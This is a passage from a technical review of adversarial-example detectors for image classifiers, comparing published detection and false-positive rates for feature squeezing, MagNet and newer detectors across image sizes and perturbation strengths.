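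Most published attacks, including those of Xu and colleagues, alter the image after it has been resized. If an attacker can only submit the original file, shrinking it averages the perturbation along with the noise. Changes that alternate from pixel to pixel largely cancel, so the attacker needs a smoother or larger perturbation.

### Prediction changes on clean photographs

A prediction-change detector doesn't add up errors over pixels, so the scaling rule doesn't apply to it. Image size can affect it only by changing how much squeezing disturbs the classifier's output for clean and attacked images. Xu and colleagues measured their classifiers' accuracy on clean images after each kind of squeezing.

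| Squeezer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.43% | 94.84% | 69.70% |
| 5-bit depth | Not reported | 94.55% | 69.40% |
| 4-bit depth | Not reported | 93.11% | 68.00% |
| 2×2 median | 99.28% | 89.29% | 65.40% |
| Non-local means 11-3-4 | Not used | 91.18% | 65.40% |

The 2×2 median filter lowers accuracy by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST, 5.55 on CIFAR-10 and 4.30 on ImageNet. The loss increases sharply from MNIST's digits to CIFAR-10's colour pictures. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, it falls slightly in percentage points but stays about the same as a share of the images the classifier originally got right, at roughly 6%. Xu and colleagues also give the ImageNet classifier's accuracy as 68.36% elsewhere, so small differences in the ImageNet results may not mean much.

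The joint detection thresholds follow the same pattern. They jump from 0.0029 on MNIST to 1.14 on CIFAR-10, with only four times as many values, but rise only to 1.21 on ImageNet, with 49 times as many again. The thresholds for individual squeezers show that there is no general trend between the two colour sets:

| Squeezer | CIFAR-10 threshold | ImageNet threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5-bit depth | 0.33 | 0.35 |
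| 3-bit depth | 1.78 | 1.44 |
| 2×2 median | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 3×3 median | 1.94 | 1.66 |
| Non-local means 11-3-2 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Non-local means 11-3-4 | 0.75 | 1.04 |

The 3×3 median filter disturbs the larger pictures less, as expected, because its window covers almost a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but little more than a hundredth of the width of an ImageNet one. Non-local means disturbs the larger pictures more, possibly because it finds fewer matching patches in a tiny picture, but Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

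These comparisons also change several things besides the number of pixels:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Seven-layer network | DenseNet | MobileNet |
| Number of classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Mean confidence | 99.39% | 92.15% | 75.48% |

When a classifier has 1,000 classes, many closely related, a slight blur can move probability from one dog breed to another. That raises the scores of clean photographs and therefore the threshold. MobileNet is also a small network designed for phones, and a larger one might react differently to squeezing.

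Low confidence also lowers the scores of attacked images. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier assigns an attacked image 98% to the wrong class, 1% to the correct class and 1% to the rest, and squeezing changes these to 4%, 92% and 4%. The score is 0.94 + 0.91 + 0.03 = 1.88, against a threshold of 1.14. On ImageNet, a comparable attack might produce 76%, 10% and 14%, and squeezing might change these to 10%, 75% and 15%. The score is then 0.66 + 0.65 + 0.01 = 1.32, against a threshold of 1.21. These outputs are invented, but the main probabilities match the average confidences that Xu and colleagues measured for CW-L2 examples and clean images. Squeezing restores the correct label in both cases, but the ImageNet example comes much closer to escaping detection.

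Xu and colleagues tested each image set at a single size, so their thresholds can't isolate the effect of resolution. That would require testing the same photographs at several sizes, with the same classes and with classifiers of the same design and similar confidence.

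## What do published comparisons show?

Published comparisons indicate that MagNet's pixel-difference detector misses small perturbations and that feature squeezing usually gets worse at detecting attacks as they get stronger. They agree much less on detection rates. For PGD on CIFAR-10 with ε of 8/255 or less, reported rates range from 8% to 100% for feature squeezing and from 0% to 65% for MagNet. Fixed-budget attacks with a large ε are easier to detect in larger images, at least for detectors trained on such attacks, but minimum-norm attacks are hard to detect at every image size tested.

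### Size pulls the two detectors in opposite directions

Aldahdooh and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. The attacks were untargeted, and the attacker did not know about the detector. Feature squeezing used its standard squeezers, with a threshold set for 5% false positives. MagNet used only two reconstruction-error detectors, without the reformer, so its figures measure detection alone.

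PGD with a limit on the L2 norm gives the clearest test of size, because only the limit changes:

| Image set | L2 limit | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.1% | 11.0% |
| MNIST | 1.5 | 96.1% | 60.8% |
| MNIST | 2 | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| SVHN | 0.3125 | 59.3% | 7.7% |
| SVHN | 0.5 | 37.6% | 24.9% |
| SVHN | 1 | 9.9% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 73.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 45.4% | 0.7% |
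| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5 | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 28.3% | 0.8% |

As the limit on perturbation size rises, feature squeezing gets worse on all four image sets. MagNet gets much better on MNIST and SVHN but hardly changes on the other two.

The two columns were measured at different false positive rates. Feature squeezing flagged 5.1–5.3% of clean images. MagNet flagged 0.2% on MNIST and 0.5–0.9% on the colour sets, although Aldahdooh and colleagues list a 5% target for the colour sets. A looser threshold would have raised MagNet's detection rates. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, however, the increase would probably not have been much larger than the increase in false positives, because MagNet flagged these PGD examples slightly less often than clean images.

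MagNet detects attacks on CIFAR-10 once the perturbation is large enough. Against FGSM, its detection rate was 0.7% at ε = 8/255, 3.1% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255. The illustrative residual model also predicts a sudden rise, but at a far smaller perturbation, with over 99% of images flagged when every value changes by two levels. The autoencoders in this test must therefore have had much larger residuals on clean images than the model assumes, or copied much of the perturbation into their output, or both.

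Feature squeezing, by contrast, detects fewer strong iterative attacks as the perturbation grows. On CIFAR-10, it detected 8.2% of PGD examples at an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 0.2% at 16/255. The 0.2% rate is far below its false positive rate of 5.1%, so squeezing changed the classifier's output less on these attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM does not follow this trend, with detection rates of 29%, 35% and 33% at 8, 16 and 32/255.

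### Why size alone does not explain feature squeezing's misses

Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the misses to squeezers designed only for small distortions. Another of their experiments suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They gave the attacker no access to the real classifier, only to a substitute that differed from it by one extra layer. The attacker built the perturbations on the substitute and then used them on the real classifier. These are feature squeezing's detection rates for PGD on CIFAR-10, in order of increasing size:

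| PGD limit | Built on the real classifier | Built on the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.25 | 73.6% | 52.2% |
| L2, 0.3125 | 67.1% | 56.8% |
| L2, 0.5 | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| L∞, 16/255 | 0.2% | 15.0% |

The perturbation limits are the same in both columns, but at 8/255 the detection rate is more than five times as high for attacks built on the substitute classifier. Perturbations built on a different classifier probably move the image less far into the wrong class, so squeezing can still return it to the correct class.

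In the right-hand column, detection rises with perturbation size and then falls. This fits the two kinds of miss described earlier. The smallest perturbations that transfer probably leave the image just over the class boundary, while the largest survive squeezing.

Feature squeezing also detected a smaller share of low-confidence attacks than of the high-confidence attacks Xu and colleagues used in 2018. With the confidence setting κ at 0, it detected 56% of CW-L∞ examples on CIFAR-10, compared with at least 98% in the 2018 test. The newer attack was also untargeted and the classifier was different, so κ may explain only part of the gap.

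### Images of the same size can give very different results

MagNet detected 66% of PGD examples on SVHN and 0.6% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Resolution cannot explain this difference, because images in both datasets have 3,072 values.

Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute MagNet's success on SVHN to the size of the perturbations, but the limit on perturbation size was the same for both datasets. SVHN's pictures of house numbers are mostly plain, so the autoencoder probably reproduces them more accurately, which makes the same perturbation stand out more. In the residual model, halving the clean residual quadruples the rise that a perturbation causes, measured in standard deviations.

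An attack's name and ε can also be misleading about the size of its perturbations. MagNet detected 57% of DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10, a much higher rate than for FGSM examples at 16/255. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, so many of these perturbations were probably larger than its name suggests. On Tiny ImageNet, MagNet detected 1.3% of DeepFool examples.

On Tiny ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of about 32/255, MagNet caught 82% of Square Attack examples but only 0.8% of BIM examples. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients. It tends to change pixel values by the full limit everywhere, whereas BIM may change many of them by less, which makes the total change smaller.

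### How closely do different studies agree?

Li and Shoukry tested smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 2/255. They ran MagNet and feature squeezing as baselines for their own detector, KoALA, and its extended version, KoALA+:

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 100% | 5% | 14% |
| MagNet | 0% | 55% | 72% |
| KoALA | 64.3% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| KoALA+ | 71.3% | 73.5% | 68.8% |

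Perturbation size cannot easily explain the first two rows. All three attacks had the same limit on perturbation size, and PGD and FGSM usually change most values in an image, so a pixel-difference detector that catches 55% of FGSM examples should catch some PGD examples too. The figures for the two baselines are whole numbers, while Li and Shoukry give their own results to two decimal places. The baseline figures may be rounded or come from a small sample, perhaps 100 images.

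The test also lacks a false positive rate for either baseline, so it cannot rank the detectors and is weak evidence about how either one handles an L∞ perturbation of 2/255.

KoALA itself makes no cleaned copy. It uses the classifier's internal description of an image, a list of numbers called an embedding, scaled so that the numbers are positive and add up to 1. Each class has a prototype, which on CIFAR-10 is the average embedding of its training images. KoALA then classifies the image in two ways:

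1. It finds the prototype with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the embedding. This measure responds to small shifts spread over many numbers.
2. It counts how many of the embedding's numbers differ from each prototype by more than a threshold, set at 0.75 times the average difference, and picks the prototype with the fewest. This count responds to large shifts in a few numbers.

KoALA raises an alarm when its two classification methods disagree. Li and Shoukry fine-tune the network on clean images so that the methods normally agree. They also prove that an attack with a limited effect on the embedding cannot fool both methods at once if the prototypes of the true and the wrong class are far enough apart. KoALA+ moves the prototypes further apart by adding a few class-encoding numbers to each embedding.

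KoALA's guarantee covers far fewer images in the harder Tiny ImageNet test than in the CIFAR-10 test. At a perturbation size of 2/255, 3,345 CIFAR-10 images met its conditions, compared with only 510 of 5,000 Tiny ImageNet images. For Tiny ImageNet, Li and Shoukry used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. KoALA detected every attack on the images that met the conditions.

Over the whole test sets at 2/255, they report precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught). Together, these imply a false positive rate if the numbers of clean and attacked images were equal:

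| Detector and image set | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoALA, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 5% |
| KoALA+, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 4% |
| KoALA, Tiny ImageNet | 0.66 | 0.85 | 44% |
| KoALA+, Tiny ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.88 | 36% |

On Tiny ImageNet, both versions of KoALA still have high recall, but each wrongly flags more than a third of clean images, so recall alone would miss most of the decline. KoALA+'s recall of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 is also hard to reconcile with its 71% detection rate against PGD at the same limit. The detection rate covers only images that the detector accepted before the attack, but the detector raises so few false alarms that this restriction cannot explain the difference.

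A third set of results comes from Kaul and colleagues, who tested MagNet and feature squeezing in 2026 as baselines for another new detector. PGD on CIFAR-10 is common to all three studies:

| Study | ε | False positives | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shoukry | 2/255 | Not given | 100% | 0% |
| Kaul and colleagues | 4/255 or 8/255 | Targets of 20% and 15% | 72% | 65% |
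| Aldahdooh and colleagues | 8/255 | 5.1% and 0.8% | 8% | 0.6% |

Feature squeezing's detection rate falls as ε rises, as expected, but the studies also used different classifiers, thresholds and squeezers. Kaul and colleagues, for instance, used only the 2×2 median filter. MagNet's results show no such trend. The looser target does not explain its 65% detection rate, because the precision Kaul and colleagues report (0.97) implies that MagNet flagged only about 2% of clean images. The studies may have used different autoencoders. Whatever the cause, a single published figure for "MagNet against PGD" is a poor guide to how another implementation will perform.

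### From small images to photographs

Tiny ImageNet images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran 13 attack settings on both datasets. Feature squeezing's average detection rate across these settings falls from 36% on CIFAR-10 to 27% on Tiny ImageNet. MagNet's falls from 6% to 1%, though most of that drop comes from the odd DeepFool result.

| Attack | Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing, Tiny ImageNet |
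|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 78.2% | 28.7% |
| CW-L∞ | 56.2% | 24.8% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 29.3% | 23.0% |
| DeepFool | 39.2% | 37.0% |
| PGD, L2 limit 0.5 | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| PGD, L∞ limit 8/255 | 8.2% | 9.7% |

Detection scores fall steeply for JSMA and CW-L∞ from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, but PGD is slightly easier to detect on the larger images. Tiny ImageNet also has 200 classes instead of 10, and its classifier was right on 64% of clean images, compared with 89% for CIFAR-10. Either of these differences, or the higher resolution, could have lowered the scores. MagNet already missed nearly all the small perturbations on CIFAR-10, so its results provide almost no evidence about the effect of resolution.

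Aldahdooh and colleagues rely on other researchers' tests for full ImageNet photographs. In one of these, MagNet did not scale well to high-resolution images and raised many false alarms. Other kinds of detectors also raised false alarms. LID, which examines the distances from an image to its neighbours inside the network, caught 82% of attacks on average but flagged about 14.5% of clean images. NIC, which checks whether the network's layers behave as they do on clean images, performed well but flagged 14.6% of clean images.

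Kaul and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. They used the same classifier design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which removes one of the differences. Their tests include a patch attack, which covers a small area with a strong pattern, and three recent methods:

- AdvAD uses a diffusion process to make changes that are hard to see.
- PGN looks for perturbations that keep working when small details change, so that they transfer to other classifiers.
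- BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while building the perturbation, also to help it transfer.

The table gives the share of attacked images that each detector flagged:

| Attack | Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing, ImageNet | MagNet, CIFAR-10 | MagNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 72% | 82% | 65% | 100% |
| Square Attack | 88% | 76% | 1% | 6% |
| Patch | 49% | 65% | 1% | 9% |
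| AdvAD | 41% | 55% | 7% | 21% |
| PGN | 59% | 68% | 1% | 1% |
| BSR | 62% | 73% | 25% | 3% |

Feature squeezing flagged more attacks on ImageNet in five of the six rows. MagNet caught every PGD example on ImageNet but missed most of the other adversarial examples on both image sets.

These percentages are not fully comparable. A detector with a fixed threshold flags the same clean images whatever the attack, so its false positive rate should be the same in every row. But if each test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the precision figures imply that feature squeezing flagged about 14% of clean ImageNet images in the Square Attack test and 73% in the BSR test. Its high recall against BSR therefore doesn't show that it can distinguish BSR images from clean ones.

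AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it should be a fairer measure. Feature squeezing averaged 0.63 over the six attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on ImageNet, which again shows no loss at higher resolution. But MagNet's AUROC figures conflict with its other results. Its precision and recall on ImageNet imply that it catches every PGD example while flagging about 9% of clean images. A detector that does this must have an AUROC of at least 0.91, but Kaul and colleagues report 0.68. They also give two accuracies for MagNet against Square Attack on CIFAR-10, 44.4% and 91.9%, and only the lower is consistent with a recall of 1%.

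The study therefore supports only broad conclusions. Feature squeezing was not consistently worse on photographs than on thumbnails, and MagNet detected little apart from PGD. The attacks were detectable, since a rival method that applies several perturbations to each image reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 against all six on ImageNet. Kaul and colleagues' own detector reached 0.97 or more. It rounds pixel values to prime numbers according to a secret key, then compares the image's neighbours in the rounded version with its neighbours inside the classifier.

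### The same photographs at three sizes

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, came close to isolating the effect of resolution. They attacked classifiers of the same design on 32×32, 64×64 and 128×128 pixel versions of ImageNet, all with the same 1,000 classes. They repeated the test with celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour.

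The detectors based on the Fourier transform break an image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and record the strength of each. Many attacks change these strengths in a distinctive way even when the changed pixels are hard to see. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to recognise these changes from clean and attacked images. This gives the detectors an advantage over MagNet and feature squeezing, which set their thresholds without using any attacked images.

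The next table includes AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. Lorenz and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, instead of the false positive rate. The last two columns give the rates that the F1 scores imply for equal numbers of clean and attacked ImageNet images.

| Attack | Missed at 32×32 | Missed at 64×64 | Missed at 128×128 | False positives at 32×32 | False positives at 128×128 |
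|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 21% | 15% |
| BIM | 12.7% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 35% | 17% |
| PGD | 11.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 36% | 17% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 34% | 33% |
| DeepFool | 53.0% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 47% | 48% |
| CW | 48.3% | 46.0% | 41.3% | 52% | 59% |

The first four attacks become easier to detect as the images grow, though the false positive rates remain too high for practical use. Detection of DeepFool and CW stays at chance at every size. At 128×128, the detector caught 59% of CW examples but also flagged 59% of clean images. Even a detector trained to find these perturbations could not reliably detect them from the strengths of the wave patterns.

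Aldahdooh and colleagues found a similar split with NSS, a detector that learns from pixel statistics of PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 6.6%, it detected 93% of PGD examples with an L∞ perturbation limit of 16/255 and 7% of those with an L2 limit of 0.25.

Lorenz and colleagues criticise RobustBench, a public ranking that tests classifiers on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. They argue that perturbations of this size are unrealistically strong because even a simple detector catches nearly all of them. Their random forest missed none on CIFAR-10, with an implied false positive rate of about 8%. But detection rates depend on the detector. In the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, MagNet and feature squeezing each missed more than 90% of PGD examples at the same limit.

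Higher resolution also stops helping when ε is small. The next table shows the share of AutoAttack attempts on ImageNet that both fooled the classifier and escaped the image detector. When nearly all attempts fool the classifier, a detector that guessed at random would miss about half of them.

| ε | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| 4/255 | 27% | 19% | 17% |
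| 2/255 | 46% | 40% | 41% |
| 1/255 | 49% | 55% | 47% |

Attackers can choose a smaller ε, and on larger images this reduces their success rate only slightly. On the portraits, AutoAttack at ε = 1/255 fooled the classifier on 28% of images at 32×32, 70% at 64×64 and 98% at 128×128. A comparison that uses the same ε at every resolution therefore gives the attack a larger perturbation than it needs on the larger images.

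A fairer comparison holds the success rate steady instead. Three of the portrait results happen to allow this:

| Portrait size | ε | Attacks that fooled the classifier | Attacks missed by the image detector | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 4/255 | 99.4% | 37.7% | 49% |
| 64×64 | 2/255 | 99.3% | 46.0% | 51% |
| 128×128 | 1/255 | 98.0% | 54.3% | 48% |

Each time the width doubles, half the ε is enough for almost the same attack success rate, and the detector gets worse. Halving ε while doubling the width keeps the largest possible L2 norm constant, which is the case where the scaling rule predicts harder detection. The image detector was already weak at 32×32, so its performance had little room to fall. A stronger version, which applies the Fourier transform to the classifier's internal feature maps, missed 29%, 32% and 41% of the same attacks at 32×32, 64×64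 and 128×128, with implied false positive rates of 28%, 17% and 36%. Overall, it did slightly better at 64×64 than at 32×32, but clearly worse at 128×128.

Higher resolution can therefore help or hurt the same detector on the same pictures, depending on whether the attacker keeps ε fixed or lowers it to the smallest value that still fools the classifier. In ordinary 8-bit image files, ε cannot go below 1/255, which is a single brightness level, so on still larger images the attacker could shrink the perturbation further only by changing fewer pixel values.

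## Can these detectors be made to work on small perturbations and large images?

Several newer detectors catch perturbations of one or two brightness levels in ImageNet photographs. However, the best results come from networks trained on the same attack used to test them, and many of these networks do much worse on other attacks. To address different causes of failure, some detectors adjust how strongly they clean each picture, some remove the picture's content before looking for a perturbation, and some use a better model of clean images.

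### Smoothing that adapts to the image

A squeezer setting that works on handwritten digits can cause many false alarms on photographs. In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) rounded pixels to different numbers of brightness values and flagged an image if the classifier's label changed. On MNIST, rounding to two values caught 94% of FGSM examples, while rounding to six caught 7%. On ImageNet, rounding to two values also caught 94%, but only 58% of the alarms were real. Rounding to six caught 85%, and 91% of the alarms were real.

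Their remedy is to choose the setting from the image's entropy,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. A picture in a single shade has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits. For colour images, they average the three channels.

| Entropy | Brightness values kept | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 bits | 2 | None |
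| 4 to 5 bits | 4 | None |
| Above 5 bits | 6 | Average over a 7×7 cross |

The cross covers 13 pixels, counting the pixel itself and three in each direction. At each pixel, the filter then keeps whichever of the rounded and smoothed values is closer to the original, which limits the damage to clean images. The detector flags an image if the classifier labels the filtered version differently.

The counts that Liang and colleagues report for ImageNet give these rates:

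| Attack | Classifier | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1/255 | GoogLeNet | 89.6% | 9.4% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepFool | GoogLeNet | 94.5% | 6.9% |
| CW-L2, κ = 0 | Inception v3 | 100% | 8.2% |
| CW-L∞ | Inception v3 | 100% | 2.7% |

Liang and colleagues' method does well on the small perturbations that MagNet's pixel detector misses, though its two CW results cover fewer than 100 images each. Like feature squeezing, it is weaker on larger perturbations, and doubling ε doubles the number of FGSM examples it misses. Liang and colleagues did not test BIM or PGD, the iterative attacks that feature squeezing often misses. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls for more tests against iterative attacks and considers the method suitable only where perturbations are very small.

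The main drawback is false alarms. Liang and colleagues report an overall false positive rate of 2.1%, but four-fifths of their clean images were digits. In the FGSM and DeepFool tests on photographs, the rate was 7.4%. The detector compares only labels, so it has no threshold that an operator could adjust to lower the rate. Ambiguous pictures cause some of these alarms. GoogLeNet labelled one picture of mixed fruit a pineapple with 20% confidence, then a lemon after filtering.

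Entropy is also a poor measure of resolution. It depends only on the share of pixels at each brightness, which barely changes when a photograph is shrunk. The rule therefore separates digits from photographs but will usually treat a photograph the same way at 64 pixels wide as at 512. Entropy is not a reliable measure of texture either, since a smooth gradient from black to white has the maximum entropy and no fine detail.

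### Allowing for texture, patch by patch

A pixel-difference detector could instead use each picture's texture to predict the size of its clean residual, and flag pictures whose residual is too far above the prediction. In the illustrative residual model, the average CW-L2 perturbation at ImageNet size adds 4.8% to the squared error of an average picture. For the detector to catch 45% of these attacks at 1% false positives, the rate the model gives at CIFAR-10 size, the prediction would have to reduce the unexplained variation between clean pictures from 20% of the mean to about 2%. That would be difficult for photographs from many cameras with different noise and compression.

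Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, tested a related idea that compares patches, though it uses a network's internal features instead of pixel residuals. The "teacher" is a standard ResNet-18 classifier. Ten small "student" networks, which see only a patch at a time (65×65 pixels on ImageNet), learn to reproduce the teacher's features on clean images. At each position, the detector measures two things:

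- how far the students' outputs are from the teacher's;
- how much the students disagree with one another.

It rescales both using their mean and standard deviation on clean images, adds them, and averages the result over the image. The students were trained only on clean images, so they should match the teacher's outputs poorly on an attacked one.

Rojas raised ε for FGSM in steps of 1/255 and compared the average score with thresholds set for 1% and 10% false positives. On MNIST and SVHN, the score crossed both thresholds before the classifier lost much accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it crossed them only between 8/255 and 16/255, when the classifier was already making more mistakes. Working in patches therefore did not make the detector sensitive to small perturbations in photographs. This may be partly because averaging over the whole picture dilutes a strong response in a few patches.

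### Looking at noise instead of content

Filters from steganalysis can also reduce the influence of picture content. They predict each pixel from its neighbours and keep only the prediction error, so smooth areas almost vanish and small irregular changes stand out. Gao and colleagues used three such filters in a two-stream network. One stream receives the colour image and the other the prediction errors, and a final network combines their features to decide whether the image is adversarial. The detector does not need access to the classifier it protects.

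The detector was trained on clean ImageNet photographs and on versions of them attacked with PGD at ε = 8/255, then tested at other perturbation sizes. The test used ten classes, and the table shows detection rates for PGD.

| ε | Colour stream only | Noise stream only | Both streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 31.0% | 88.8% | 70.2% |
| 4/255 | 63.4% | 97.7% | 90.4% |
| 6/255 | 87.2% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
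| 8/255 | 92.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The detector's success at small ε comes mostly from its noise stream. At ε = 2/255, the noise stream alone caught more examples than the full detector on each of the five attacks tested, so adding colour information reduced detection where perturbations were smallest.

Gao and colleagues give no false positive rate, but their other figures can be used to calculate a lower limit for it. The noise stream's AUROC for PGD at 2/255 was 0.826, and a detector with that AUROC can catch 88.8% of attacks only if it also flags at least 7% of clean images. The tests included no minimum-norm attacks, so they don't show whether the noise stream would detect CW or DeepFool.

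The full detector was trained on examples made with VGG16, and it also caught fewer attacks built on a different classifier. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it caught 94% of BIM examples built on VGG16 but 51% of those built on Inception v3. The network accepts only one image size, so an operator who changes the resolution has to train a new detector.

### Extracting the perturbation

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, train a network to output the perturbation itself, without the image detail that an ordinary residual also contains. Their extractor is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and expands it again while passing fine detail across by shortcuts. It learns from pairs of clean and attacked images in two ways:

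- Its output should match the true δ for an attacked image and be zero for a clean one.
- Subtracting its output from the image should let the classifier find the correct label.

A second network then decides whether the extracted pattern came from an attack.

On CIFAR-10, they trained a separate version on each of three attacks. The test sets were half clean and half attacked, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. These are the results with ResNet-50 as the classifier:

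| Trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on CW | Tested on DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.5% |
| CW | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.0% | 50.3% | 89.9% |

The version trained on PGD also detects CW, but the version trained on CW does not detect PGD, and neither detects DeepFool. Changing the classifier made little difference, so the extractor seems to learn the patterns an attack algorithm produces more than the weaknesses of a particular classifier.

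Dong and colleagues enlarged the perturbations when they compared their extractor with MagNet on ImageNet, so the results are weak evidence about small perturbations. The extractor reached nearly 100% accuracy and MagNet 58%, but the extractor had also been trained on all three attacks in the test. Subtracting the extracted pattern repaired many images, much as MagNet's reformer aims to do. For MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy on attacked images from 6% to 54%, compared with 67% on clean ones.

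### Reconstruction with diffusion models

MagNet's tiny autoencoder is a crude model of clean images, so a stronger generative model might produce a more useful copy. A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many levels, and it can generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step.

Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, ran an existing diffusion model backwards to turn each image into noise, then forwards to turn the noise into a new copy. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell copies of clean images from copies of attacked ones, instead of measuring the residual. They used only attacks that had fooled the classifier. The table gives their ImageNet results at 224×224 pixels.

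| Attack | ε | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 2/255 | 97.7% | 1.3% |
| PGD | 1/255 | 95.0% | 8.7% |
| FGSM | 1/255 | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 96.4% | 3.8% |
| CW | No fixed limit | 90.1% | 12.4% |

This is strong evidence that even a one-level perturbation leaves a trace that a network can learn to detect. CW is still the hardest attack in the table to detect. If one image in 1,000 were a CW attack, only about one alarm in 140 would be real. Lorenz and colleagues also report 93.6% detection for DeepFool, but every figure in that row matches the row for Square Attack at 2/255, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

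When the PGD test at ε = 1/255 was repeated on 512×512 images, detection rose from 95.0% to 98.5%, and the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 2.6%. Because ε stayed the same, this result does not cover an attacker who uses the smallest perturbation that works at 512×512.

The method takes a lot of compute because it runs the diffusion model through 1,000 denoising steps for each image. Its performance drops quickly with fewer steps. With 500 steps, it detected 78% of PGD examples with a perturbation size of 1/255 and flagged 17% of clean images. With 250, it detected 98% but also flagged 92% of clean images.

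A diffusion model can also provide a score without fully reconstructing the image. This score is a vector that points in a direction in which a small change would make the image more probable, and its length indicates how unusual the image is. For an ideal denoiser, the score equals the residual with its sign reversed, divided by the noise variance, so it has the same weakness as a pixel residual. *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (2023) compares score lengths for 200 clean and adversarial ImageNet images. Most clean images had shorter scores, but the two groups overlapped considerably, and the lengths depended on the amount of noise added. The proposed remedy is to add many amounts of noise to each image, average the resulting scores, and measure how far the average is from those of clean images.

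*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) shows that cleaning with a diffusion model can make a classifier mislabel a new clean image that it would otherwise get right. In a prediction-change detector, this would cause a false alarm. *FlowPure* (2025) replaces diffusion with a related generative method, a continuous normalizing flow, and includes preliminary detection tests. Two of its versions are trained on adversarial examples, one on PGD and the other on CW, so they still require a choice of which attacks to train on, even with a stronger generator.

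A better generator does not stop an attacker who knows the detector either. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tests this on a different task, telling AI-generated images from real ones. It attacks three diffusion-reconstruction detectors, including AEROBLADE, using PGD at ε = 8/255, and their accuracy falls to almost zero for images from all four generators tested.

### Training on attacks or on clean images only

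Training on attacks helps because a norm discards most of the information in a residual. In the residual model, the average CW-L2 perturbation on ImageNet raises the squared error by only 0.24 standard deviations. A detector given the exact pattern of δ could measure how strongly the residual matched it. If residual values at different pixels were independent, the match would stand out by about 85 standard deviations (0.666 divided by 2/255). Real detectors aren't given δ, and neighbouring residuals are related, but the gap shows how much a detector could gain by learning even part of the pattern.

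The drawback is that the detector may learn a pattern specific to one attack. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to a classifier and found that training on one attack also helped against similar and weaker ones. When Gao and colleagues trained this design on ImageNet with PGD at 8/255, it detected 91% of attacks at that size, 42% at 4/255 and 6% at 2/255. Its AUROC at 2/255 was still 0.73, so adjusting the threshold might catch some of the missed attacks.

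A detector's performance can depend heavily on which attack it was trained on, even when the attacks are as similar as BIM and PGD. Gao and colleagues' two-stream detector caught at least 94% of examples from every attack at 8/255 after training on PGD, but only 64–70% after training on BIM. The noise stream alone, trained on BIM, caught only 16% of BIM examples, perhaps because BIM disturbs neighbouring pixels the least. Lorenz and colleagues' diffusion detector also transferred poorly to attacks missing from its training data.

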